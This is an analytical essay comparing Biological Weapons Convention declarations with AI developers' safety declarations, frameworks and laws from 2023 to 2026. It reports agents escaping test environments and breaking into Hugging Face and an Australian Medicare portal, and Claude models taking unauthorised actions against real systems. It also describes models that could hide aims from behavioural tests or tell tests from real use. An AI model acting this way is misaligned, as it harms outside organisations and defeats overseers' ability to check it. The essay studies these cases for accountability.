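Few specialists think that the forms have succeeded. Shearer and colleagues deny that the forms have meaningfully affected confidence. UNIDIR's *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (2022) says the protocol talks failed to agree on a regime able to ensure confidence in compliance, which implies that the existing forms do not ensure it either. But most critics want to repair the forms, not abolish them. Marie Isabelle Chevrier wrote "Doubts About Confidence" (1998) and, with Gregory Koblentz, "Modernizing Confidence-Building Measures for the Biological Weapons Convention" (2011). Filippa Lentzos's "Submit and ... forget?" criticizes what happens to returns after states file them. Rappert and Gould, by contrast, suspect that more work on the forms could be counterproductive, and want states to ask first what gives them confidence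 in one another.

These verdicts are not fully independent. The field is small, and the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed included Chevrier, Koblentz, Rappert and Gould. Agreement among the verdicts is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

There is also no comparable treaty without the forms. Every member was asked to file from 1987, so no group of states can serve as a control. Comparing the years before and after 1987 doesn't help much, because the Cold War ended soon after the exchange began. Comparing states that file with states that don't is no better, because filers tend to be richer and more interested in the treaty, and the two members whose secret programmes later came to light both filed.

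The evidence is also biased towards failures. False returns by the Soviet Union and South Africa have led to books, trials and parliamentary reports, but nobody writes a history of an official finding a good explanation for a puzzling laboratory in a neighbour's return. Such successes could be fairly common and still go unrecorded, although there are probably not many, because the returns have few regular readers.

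New evidence could reduce some of this uncertainty. The Russian archives might show whether anyone in Moscow worried about the forms before filing them. If governments opened their old restricted returns, scholars could check them against what is now known. The most useful evidence would be a government's estimates of another state's compliance from before and after its analysts read that state's return. A government that calls the returns central to its assessments presumably has such files, and could release one from the 1990s in which a return changed the analysts' minds.

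## What AI developers declare about safety, 2023–2026

Developers of advanced AI models began making formal promises about safety in 2023. That July, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and in October the G7 issued a code of conduct for AI developers. By December 2026, a large developer could come under five prominent schemes, two of them legally binding.

| Scheme | Who files | What they declare | Who checks | If false or missing |
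|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies that sign | A safety framework, with risk limits they choose | Nobody | Criticism |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | Any organisation that wishes to | Answers to a public questionnaire | Nobody | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, August 2025 | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | A safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
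| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Mainly developers with very large models and yearly revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, a report with each new model, critical incidents | The state attorney general, if something looks wrong | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Companies that sign | Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Outside evaluators, "where appropriate" | Criticism |

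### Promises to governments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it assessed severe risks and at what point it would call a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that point.

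That last promise is stronger than anything in the later Paris text. But each company sets its own limit and judges whether a model has reached it, and the commitments didn't assign anyone to read the frameworks. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signers had published a framework.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a dispute between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin complained that the third version of the company's policy had dropped its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, since a company that wrote its first policy in 2023 could hardly have foreseen what it would need in 2026. But anyone who had relied on the earlier commitment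 had no way to enforce it.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed at first. The text remained open to new endorsements, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, without Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

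Official copies of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on one word. The Élysée's version and the Dutch one list verification among the areas in which the participants urgently wanted results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. Canada's copy went online about an hour before the French one, so it may be an earlier draft.

The text includes no verification mechanism. Developers commit to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as too weak. The signers "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

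Two of its provisions are more concrete. Developers promise to install mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, and an outside engineer could test whether they work. The signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a shared public repository. If they do, readers will be able to compare companies, which is difficult while each writes its safety reports in its own way.

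### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The OECD runs the scheme most like the BWC's yearly forms. It launched the scheme on 7 February 2025, at the G7's request, to show how organisations apply the 2023 code of conduct. The structured questions follow the code's eleven actions and cover subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

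Taking part in the OECD's reporting system for the G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct is voluntary. The OECD warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers before it publishes them, and that the organisations alone are responsible for what they write. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* points out that the OECD lists participants under the Hiroshima brand without endorsing or certifying them. Anyone can read every answer, whereas most BWC returns are closed to the public.

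The questions mostly concern practices and policies, so a company can fully and truthfully describe how it handles incidents without mentioning any that have occurred. The answers are procedural declarations, meaning statements that certain steps were followed, and they do not show that the steps worked.

Few organisations have filed reports. Ten large firms, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had pledged to join the first round. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports in April 2025, and the total for the round eventually reached 25. Nobody can calculate a participation rate, because there is no list of organisations that ought to file. For the same reason, a reader can't tell whether a company without a report declined to file or never heard of the scheme.

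In a study for the OECD, Perset and Fialho Esposito examined answers from 20 organisations in various countries and industries about how they identify and manage risks. Such a study helps show what is normal in the industry, and nobody produces an equivalent for the BWC's returns. But the study relies on what the organisations wrote about themselves. A second study is due, based on reports that the OECD received by 1 September 2026.

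On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire, designed particularly to attract small and medium-sized businesses. This will probably increase the number of reports, but readers would learn little from the increase about the most dangerous systems, because only a handful of companies build them and the largest had already promised to file.

The people who fill in the answers seem to find the work worthwhile. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, notes that participants reported several benefits inside their own organisations. Officials who compile BWC returns describe similar benefits.

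### Two laws

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it at least once a year, and publish a report with each new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

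The law requires developers to state how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an audit. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer can face a penalty for making them or for breaking its own framework. Since there is no inspector, the attorney general would usually need a tip to discover either offence. The law protects certain employees who report dangers.

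Because a company is liable for breaking its framework, it has some reason to publish an undemanding one. Calvin accuses Anthropic of doing this. He says the separate "frontier compliance framework" it wrote to satisfy the law is weaker than its own policy and contains nothing binding on models that staff use internally. Amodei again cited flexibility, and replied that Anthropic had argued for a stronger law than the one California passed. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want strict rules for everyone and still limit what it could be sued for under existing rules.

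The state law may not last in its present form. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has shared a draft bill with Congress that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules.

The European Union goes further with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Most large Western developers signed it. Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the law still binds both.

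A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sends the Commission's AI Office a safety framework, then a report on each model explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also hire independent evaluators unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The public may see only a summary of these documents.

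The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it. It can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. None of the other four schemes expressly empowers an authority to examine a model. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, so it has had four months to use them.

### What METR found at Anthropic

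The best evidence on the accuracy of such declarations comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. During 2026 it reviewed parts of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In every review, METR agreed with the company's conclusion but found fault with part of the argument for it.

The first, by METR (2026), appeared in May. Anthropic had reported very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought readers could learn little from the survey because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

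METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's report based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A reader of the report would thus have reached the right answer for reasons that did not support it. Anthropic then planned corrections, and METR wrote a second version of its review to cover them.

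The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and deals at length with misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. It rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It also includes a list of limitations and Claude's own review of the assessment.

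On 20 October, METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They judged that the risk was probably low, as Anthropic had concluded, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do. That judgment may not hold for a more capable model. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

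The reviewers had seen the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because the same people could compare the public account with a fuller one, this is more direct evidence on whether an unchecked declaration gives false comfort than almost anything historians of the BWC have found. However, it is one group's judgement about one company, and outsiders can't check it against the withheld examples.

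Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they worked from the internal report alone, that their review was "relatively lightweight", and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers have to trust the two organizations on this.

The terms have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. It can still remove confidential information.

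The effect of that exception was clear within weeks. METR's evaluators had far more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and were free to state their main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR's agreement with Anthropic let it disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

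Commercial secrecy is a reasonable motive, and the redactions may well have been justified. But readers must trust METR's judgement about them, much as outside scientists in 1988 had to decide whether to trust the CIA's secret evidence about Sverdlovsk. METR is at least more independent than the company.

A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic by finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automating that research in the August report, so it was both setting the threshold and judging whether its models had crossed it.

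Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, thinks that talk of verification is premature because companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety that can be cleanly verified or falsified", and because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the tests.

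The reviews largely support her view. METR could show that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, because that is a matter of fact. It could not show that "very unlikely" was wrong, only that the argument for it was weak. But its reviewers did find weaknesses that Anthropic had not pointed out, and they did so before the science was settled. An auditor who can't certify that a model is safe can still report that the evidence for its safety is weaker than it looks.

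### When companies reported incidents

A report that something has gone wrong is easier to check than a claim that risk is low, because it describes an event, often with a victim who can confirm it. In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into several real organisations. The companies responsible published a good deal about these cases, but often late, partly because they had not noticed the break-ins at first.

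OpenAI reported on 21 July that one of its agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported that, according to people familiar with the investigation, the agent had been hacking for days and OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

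Anthropic's first account of its incidents was incomplete. On 30 July it described three cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 records of past tests, but the search missed a batch that contained a fourth case, from January. Staff found the batch in August while gathering records for METR, an outside reviewer that had not yet begun reading. The discovery is one of the clearest benefits of outside review in 2026.

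Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. The breadth of the search is reassuring, but it relied on a model from the family under investigation.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. It had written to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Calvin noted that the company later walked back this letter. Anthropic's September assessment judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real. The original facts about the misconfiguration were true, but the company had interpreted them too quickly.

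In another case, a government body found and reported the problem independently of the developer. While testing Claude Mythos 5, the UK's AI Security Institute found that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, alongside an independent investigation.

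### The Medicare breach

The fullest record of a late disclosure comes from Australia. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. In November, the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about what followed, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) assembled a timeline from them.

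OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. The email went to an address for public reports of security flaws, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach for another week.

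The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public about two weeks after the email. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports him saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long". His criticism was fair. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell the Australian government, which then took nine days to tell the prime minister. A duty to report promptly would have shortened only the 29-day delay.

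None of the five schemes clearly obliged OpenAI to tell Australia anything. The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima questionnaire set no time limit for reporting an incident, and the Paris Call did not yet exist. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law's definition of such an incident centres on death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe, so it probably doesn't cover a break-in at a statistics portal.

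The EU's code sets the tightest deadlines. A signer must send a first report within two days of learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If the portal had been European, and the AI Office had judged the breach serious and applied the rule to an internal agent, OpenAI's report would have been due by 17 August at the latest, 24 days before the company wrote to Australia. The Australian government now has a stronger case for its own AI safety law, which it wants to introduce in 2027.

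## What the treaty's record implies for AI safety declarations

A safety declaration may be false, as the Soviet returns were. Even a true declaration may show little, because the developer may have followed a procedure that nobody has proved to make a model safe.

Almost the only risk with the BWC's declarations was that they might be false. If a state truthfully says it has no weapons programme, no further research is needed to show that it is keeping its main promise. Some of the forms reveal less, even when the answers are true. On Form E, for instance, a government can truthfully tick a box to say that it has a law against biological weapons, even if nobody enforces it. But the treaty's central question was whether weapons work existed. An AI company, by contrast, can describe its safety tests honestly and still not know whether its model is dangerous.

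*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how one government could confirm another's statements about its large AI systems. It adds that confirming a model's low score on a risk test would not show that the model was safe, and it leaves to other research whether low scores indicate safety.

The difficulty is greatest when a company claims that something is absent. Most safety tests are behavioural, meaning that testers give a model questions or tasks and watch what it does. A successful cyberattack in a test shows that the model can carry one out, but a failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, that it is hiding it, or that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model concealing an aim throughout testing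 leaves the same record as one that never had it. They consider behavioural tests adequate for many narrower claims, such as limits on bias, but for claims about hidden aims they want evaluators to look inside the model as well. They cite an experiment in which simple detectors applied to a model's internal signals caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. The scenarios were artificial, however, and the method requires access that outside evaluators rarely get.

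Inspectors alone can't ensure that a model declared safe is safe, as an invented example shows. Suppose one model in twenty is dangerous, and the best tests catch 60 per cent of dangerous models without flagging any safe ones. If every developer runs the tests and reports the results truthfully, a model that passes still has about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Inspectors could confirm that every report is accurate without lowering that figure, because the remaining risk comes from dangerous models the tests miss.

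According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model to be past a danger threshold. A declaration form should allow such answers, since a form that offers only "pass" and "fail" pushes an uncertain company towards "pass".

### Where the comparison with biology holds

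*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements, including the BWC, and concludes that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification. It attributes the treaty's failure to detect the Soviet programme to its lack of verification and its reliance on self-reporting. The history supports a narrower conclusion. The Soviet programme ran for a dozen years under the treaty before there were any declarations to falsify, and UN inspectors with far stronger powers misjudged Iraq for four years.

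Several of the treaty's more specific weaknesses reappear in AI in somewhat different forms. Both fields are dual use. A model that finds software flaws, for example, helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) praises the treaty for defining biological weapons by purpose, because that definition can cover future technology. But it identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent, and the resulting lack of verification, as the treaty's critical weakness. AI regulators can avoid part of this problem by assessing what a model can do, whatever its developer intends. Purpose matters more when a government builds the model, because other states will want to know what it is for.

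The treaty's forms aged because diplomats hardly changed them after 1991. AI companies, by contrast, change their safety frameworks often and do not always say how. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments through 43 versions of the frameworks published by twelve developers, and checks whether a reader could learn what had changed from the company's own account of each revision. For 64 per cent of the material changes, the account did not clearly identify the change. The figure falls to 30 per cent if a vague mention of the type of commitment is enough. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave those unannounced (70 per cent) than changes that strengthened one (52 per cent). On nine occasions a company replaced a file with altered text under the same version label or at the same web address.

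These figures probably overstate the weakening somewhat, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. A Claude model did the first round of classification, although its developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied, and no second person independently checked Zhu's decisions. Even so, "we followed our framework" means little unless the reader knows which version the company followed. California requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Zhu points out that a justification explains why a framework changed but may not list what changed, and proposes requiring developers to list every change.

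Legal definitions can also become outdated. Under SB 53, California's technology department can recommend new definitions of terms such as "frontier model", but the legislature has to adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This process is slow compared with AI development, though a state legislature can still act faster than 189 governments that need consensus.

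Published AI declarations have more readers than the BWC's returns. Zhu cites one assessment that scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and a non-profit organisation records edits that companies don't announce. Much less is known about who reads the documents that go only to officials. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California should receive reports from large developers about every three months on the models they use internally. The BWC's record suggests these reports will be of little use unless state officials compare each one with the last and ask about the differences.

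Some outsiders have more power than others to question an AI company's declaration. A foreign government, customer or academic with doubts can usually only write to the company. Members of Congress had little more success when they asked OpenAI about further incidents involving its agents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that the company refused to tell them. Law enforcement can do more. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, around the start of October 2026. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at both OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same time. Both authorities acted only after agents' break-ins had become public. OpenAI had reportedly known about one of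 these, involving a German wiki site, for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers revealed it.

### Where AI is easier to check than biology

Anyone with an account can repeat a published test on a released model and compare the result with the developer's, whereas nobody could do anything similar with the laboratories at Obolensk. However, outside testers can show that a model has an ability more easily than that it lacks one, and the company may have updated the model since its own tests. Seth and Sankarapu also cite research in which models could tell a test from real use. Outsiders can't test models that a company keeps for itself at all, such as the agent that hacked Australia's Medicare portal.

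AI training also leaves larger physical traces than biological work, whose traces a laboratory can clean up, as Georgetown Security Studies Review notes. Baker and colleagues focus on AI work that occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. Such work needs buildings, a lot of electricity and equipment that few companies make.

Under one proposal, owners and users of large groups of chips would declare what they have and what they use it for. Verifiers would check that the declared work took place as described and followed the rules, and would also look for undeclared work on known chips and for hidden chips. The Soviet government misdescribed the institute at Sverdlovsk and omitted other sites, so checking only the accuracy of its entries would have missed part of the deception.

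Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found the same weakness in nuclear inspections. An early system concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Its stronger successors have had no known major failures, but there have been few known attempts to cheat them, and successful cheating would not appear in the record.

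Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking AI declarations:

- security features inside the chips that record their work
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Satellite photographs and financial audits could help verify declarations about AI, though a determined cheat could evade them. Verifiers could also compare the total capacity of a company's chips with the computing work it declared, much as inspectors in Iraq compared imports with plausible needs.

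Many of the chip-based methods do not exist yet or have had little testing, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round them until research advances. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. But access requires a government's consent, and the BWC's members never gave one another that consent.

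Chip records also provide more direct evidence about training than about safety tests, which can be much smaller jobs that are hard to distinguish from a company's other work. They could still show that the model a company tested was the one it trained and released. Chips with suitable security features can run a test on a secret model without showing the model to the tester or the test questions to the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

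Governments can also punish companies, whereas the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. But SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the companies with the most duties under the law, and only the attorney general can seek it, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). An analysis by a California State Assembly committee shows that legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The European Union's fines, which rise with a company's worldwide turnover, are a much stronger threat. Neither law would help much if a government made a false declaration about its own AI programme, because other states would face almost the same problem as they did under the treaty.

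### Where AI is harder to check

The main difficulty is the speed of AI development. A yearly declaration is tolerable for a laboratory that may stand for decades, but an AI developer could test, release and replace a model before the declaration was due. To be useful, reports have to accompany each model and each significant update. Any fixed limit on computing power also loses its value over time, because better chips and more efficient methods let developers build more capable models with fewer resources. Baker and colleagues therefore think that verification can't hold back a given ability for ever. They expect it to cover the most advanced systems while governments and companies use the time gained to prepare defences.

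Models are also easier to hide than the equipment that produces them. A copy of a model is a set of files, which staff can move or delete far more easily than a cellar full of growth medium. A verifier who counts chips correctly may still not know where all the copies are.

Commercial secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for biology. A complete AI declaration of the kind that Baker and colleagues propose would include the company's most valuable property, the model itself and the code that trained it. They suggest using secure computers that the two sides build or inspect together and that release only a short result such as "compliant". This could work for a yes-or-no rule, but it would be much less useful for judging a long argument about why a risk is low, because there the evidence matters more than the verdict.

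### One imagined declaration

Suppose a developer in California publishes a report with a new model. In it, the company names the dangerous-capability tests it says it ran before release, covering biology, cyberattacks and AI research, and reports that the model passed.

A dishonest developer would be unlikely to invent tests, because too many employees would know that nobody had run them. It could mislead in less risky ways.

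| What the company did | Evidence that could expose it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never ran one of the tests | Computer logs for the dates it gave | The company and any cloud provider |
| Tested an earlier, weaker version | A digital fingerprint of the tested model, compared with the released one | The company, or a regulator that asked for it |
| Ran the tests with little effort to draw out the model's abilities | A repeat of the tests by skilled outsiders | Anyone with access to the released model |
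| Ran the tests several times and reported the best result | The logs of every attempt | The company |
| Relaxed the pass mark after seeing the scores | Archived copies of its framework | The public |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The quoted sentence would be false only in the first case, because in the other four the company did run the tests before release. SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements might cover those four cases, but a prosecutor would have to argue about what the reader was entitled to assume, and the company could reply that it had acted in good faith.

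A better form would leave less room for such arguments. It could have fields for the fingerprint of the tested model, the date of each test, the number of attempts, the computing time, the names of any outside testers and the date the company set the pass mark. The most useful lesson from Iraq's declarations is that every detail the Iraqi government added gave inspectors something to compare with invoices, packaging or hospital records. Form F gave readers of the BWC returns little to check, because a few lines of summary were enough to complete it.

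Suppose a university researcher repeats the biology test on the released model and gets a much higher score than the developer reported. The researcher can publish the result and write to the company, but can't demand its logs. California's attorney general can investigate. If the company sells the model in Europe, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself. If the developer had made the same statement only in the OECD's public questionnaire, nobody would be responsible for following it up. A foreign government worried about the model would have to ask the company directly or through the US government.

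The developer would probably have an explanation. It might say that the researcher had used better prompts, or that it had updated the model since its tests. Either could be true, and the logs would help to check. If they showed an honest difference in method, the developer should correct its report and improve the test. If they showed that staff had tested a weaker version, the attorney general could sue over a misleading statement or a breach of the developer's own framework. The Commission could fine the developer and order it to withdraw the model.

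Third, the logs may show that the company tested the right model carefully and reported everything accurately, but that its test missed a danger. The company might then have broken no rule. Punishing it would discourage honest reports, and only a better test would have protected anyone.

### Protecting insiders

Employees would be among the first to know about most of the deceptions in the table. Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet programme from defectors. Protecting insiders is one of the few checks on AI declarations that need no new technology.

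California already offers whistleblowers some protection. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. They may report serious dangers within the company, to the attorney general or to federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and a whistleblower who wins a case can recover legal fees, according to the National Law Review. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law covers. An engineer with no safety duties who noticed that colleagues had tested the wrong version might not be protected.

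Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law, but the AI risks that worry employees may not be illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A legal duty to make accurate declarations would help such people indirectly, because an employee who reported a declaration they knew to be false would be reporting an offence.

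Relying on outside evaluators raises a newer problem. At the end of September 2026, several AI companies signed a White House accord promising, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". According to Turner and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two days after its president signed. Korbak had been a contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

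Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the company has not published the evidence. Turner and colleagues treat the case as proof that self-policing fails, but they also help whistleblowers professionally. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted by Nolan, was more cautious. He said that California law generally protects disclosures to the government or within a company. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to a private safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A company has a legitimate interest in stopping staff from handing its designs to any group that calls itself a safety organisation.

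A narrower rule could meet his concern. The law could require a company that names an outside evaluator in its declaration to list the subjects staff may discuss freely with that evaluator, and could bar retaliation for anything they say on those subjects. Baker and colleagues suggest similar limits, as well as anonymous reports and financial rewards. They would let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet verifiers regularly in person, so that a meeting would not in itself mark someone as an informer.

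To protect whistleblowers, an agreement between states has to give them a way out of their country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have its parties offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and treat mistreatment of them as a violation. Vladimir Pasechnik had no such promise when he defected. The draft would also let parties inspect suspected sites based on credible information.

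Insiders do not expose violations quickly or reliably. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and was about fifteen years old when Pasechnik left. AI projects are much smaller. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, though these lists leave out some staff who might notice a violation. The number of people involved could fall as AI models take over more of the work. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training models that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. This safeguard would depend on the people who train the models, who could leave the behaviour out.

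### Would stricter checks drive companies away?

The main objection to stricter checks is that fewer companies and governments would accept them, and there is good evidence for this. The United States rejected the BWC protocol in 2001, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. SB 53 dropped the requirement for outside safety assessments, which Seth and Sankarapu describe as keeping the claims and removing the means of checking them. But SB 53 became law, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

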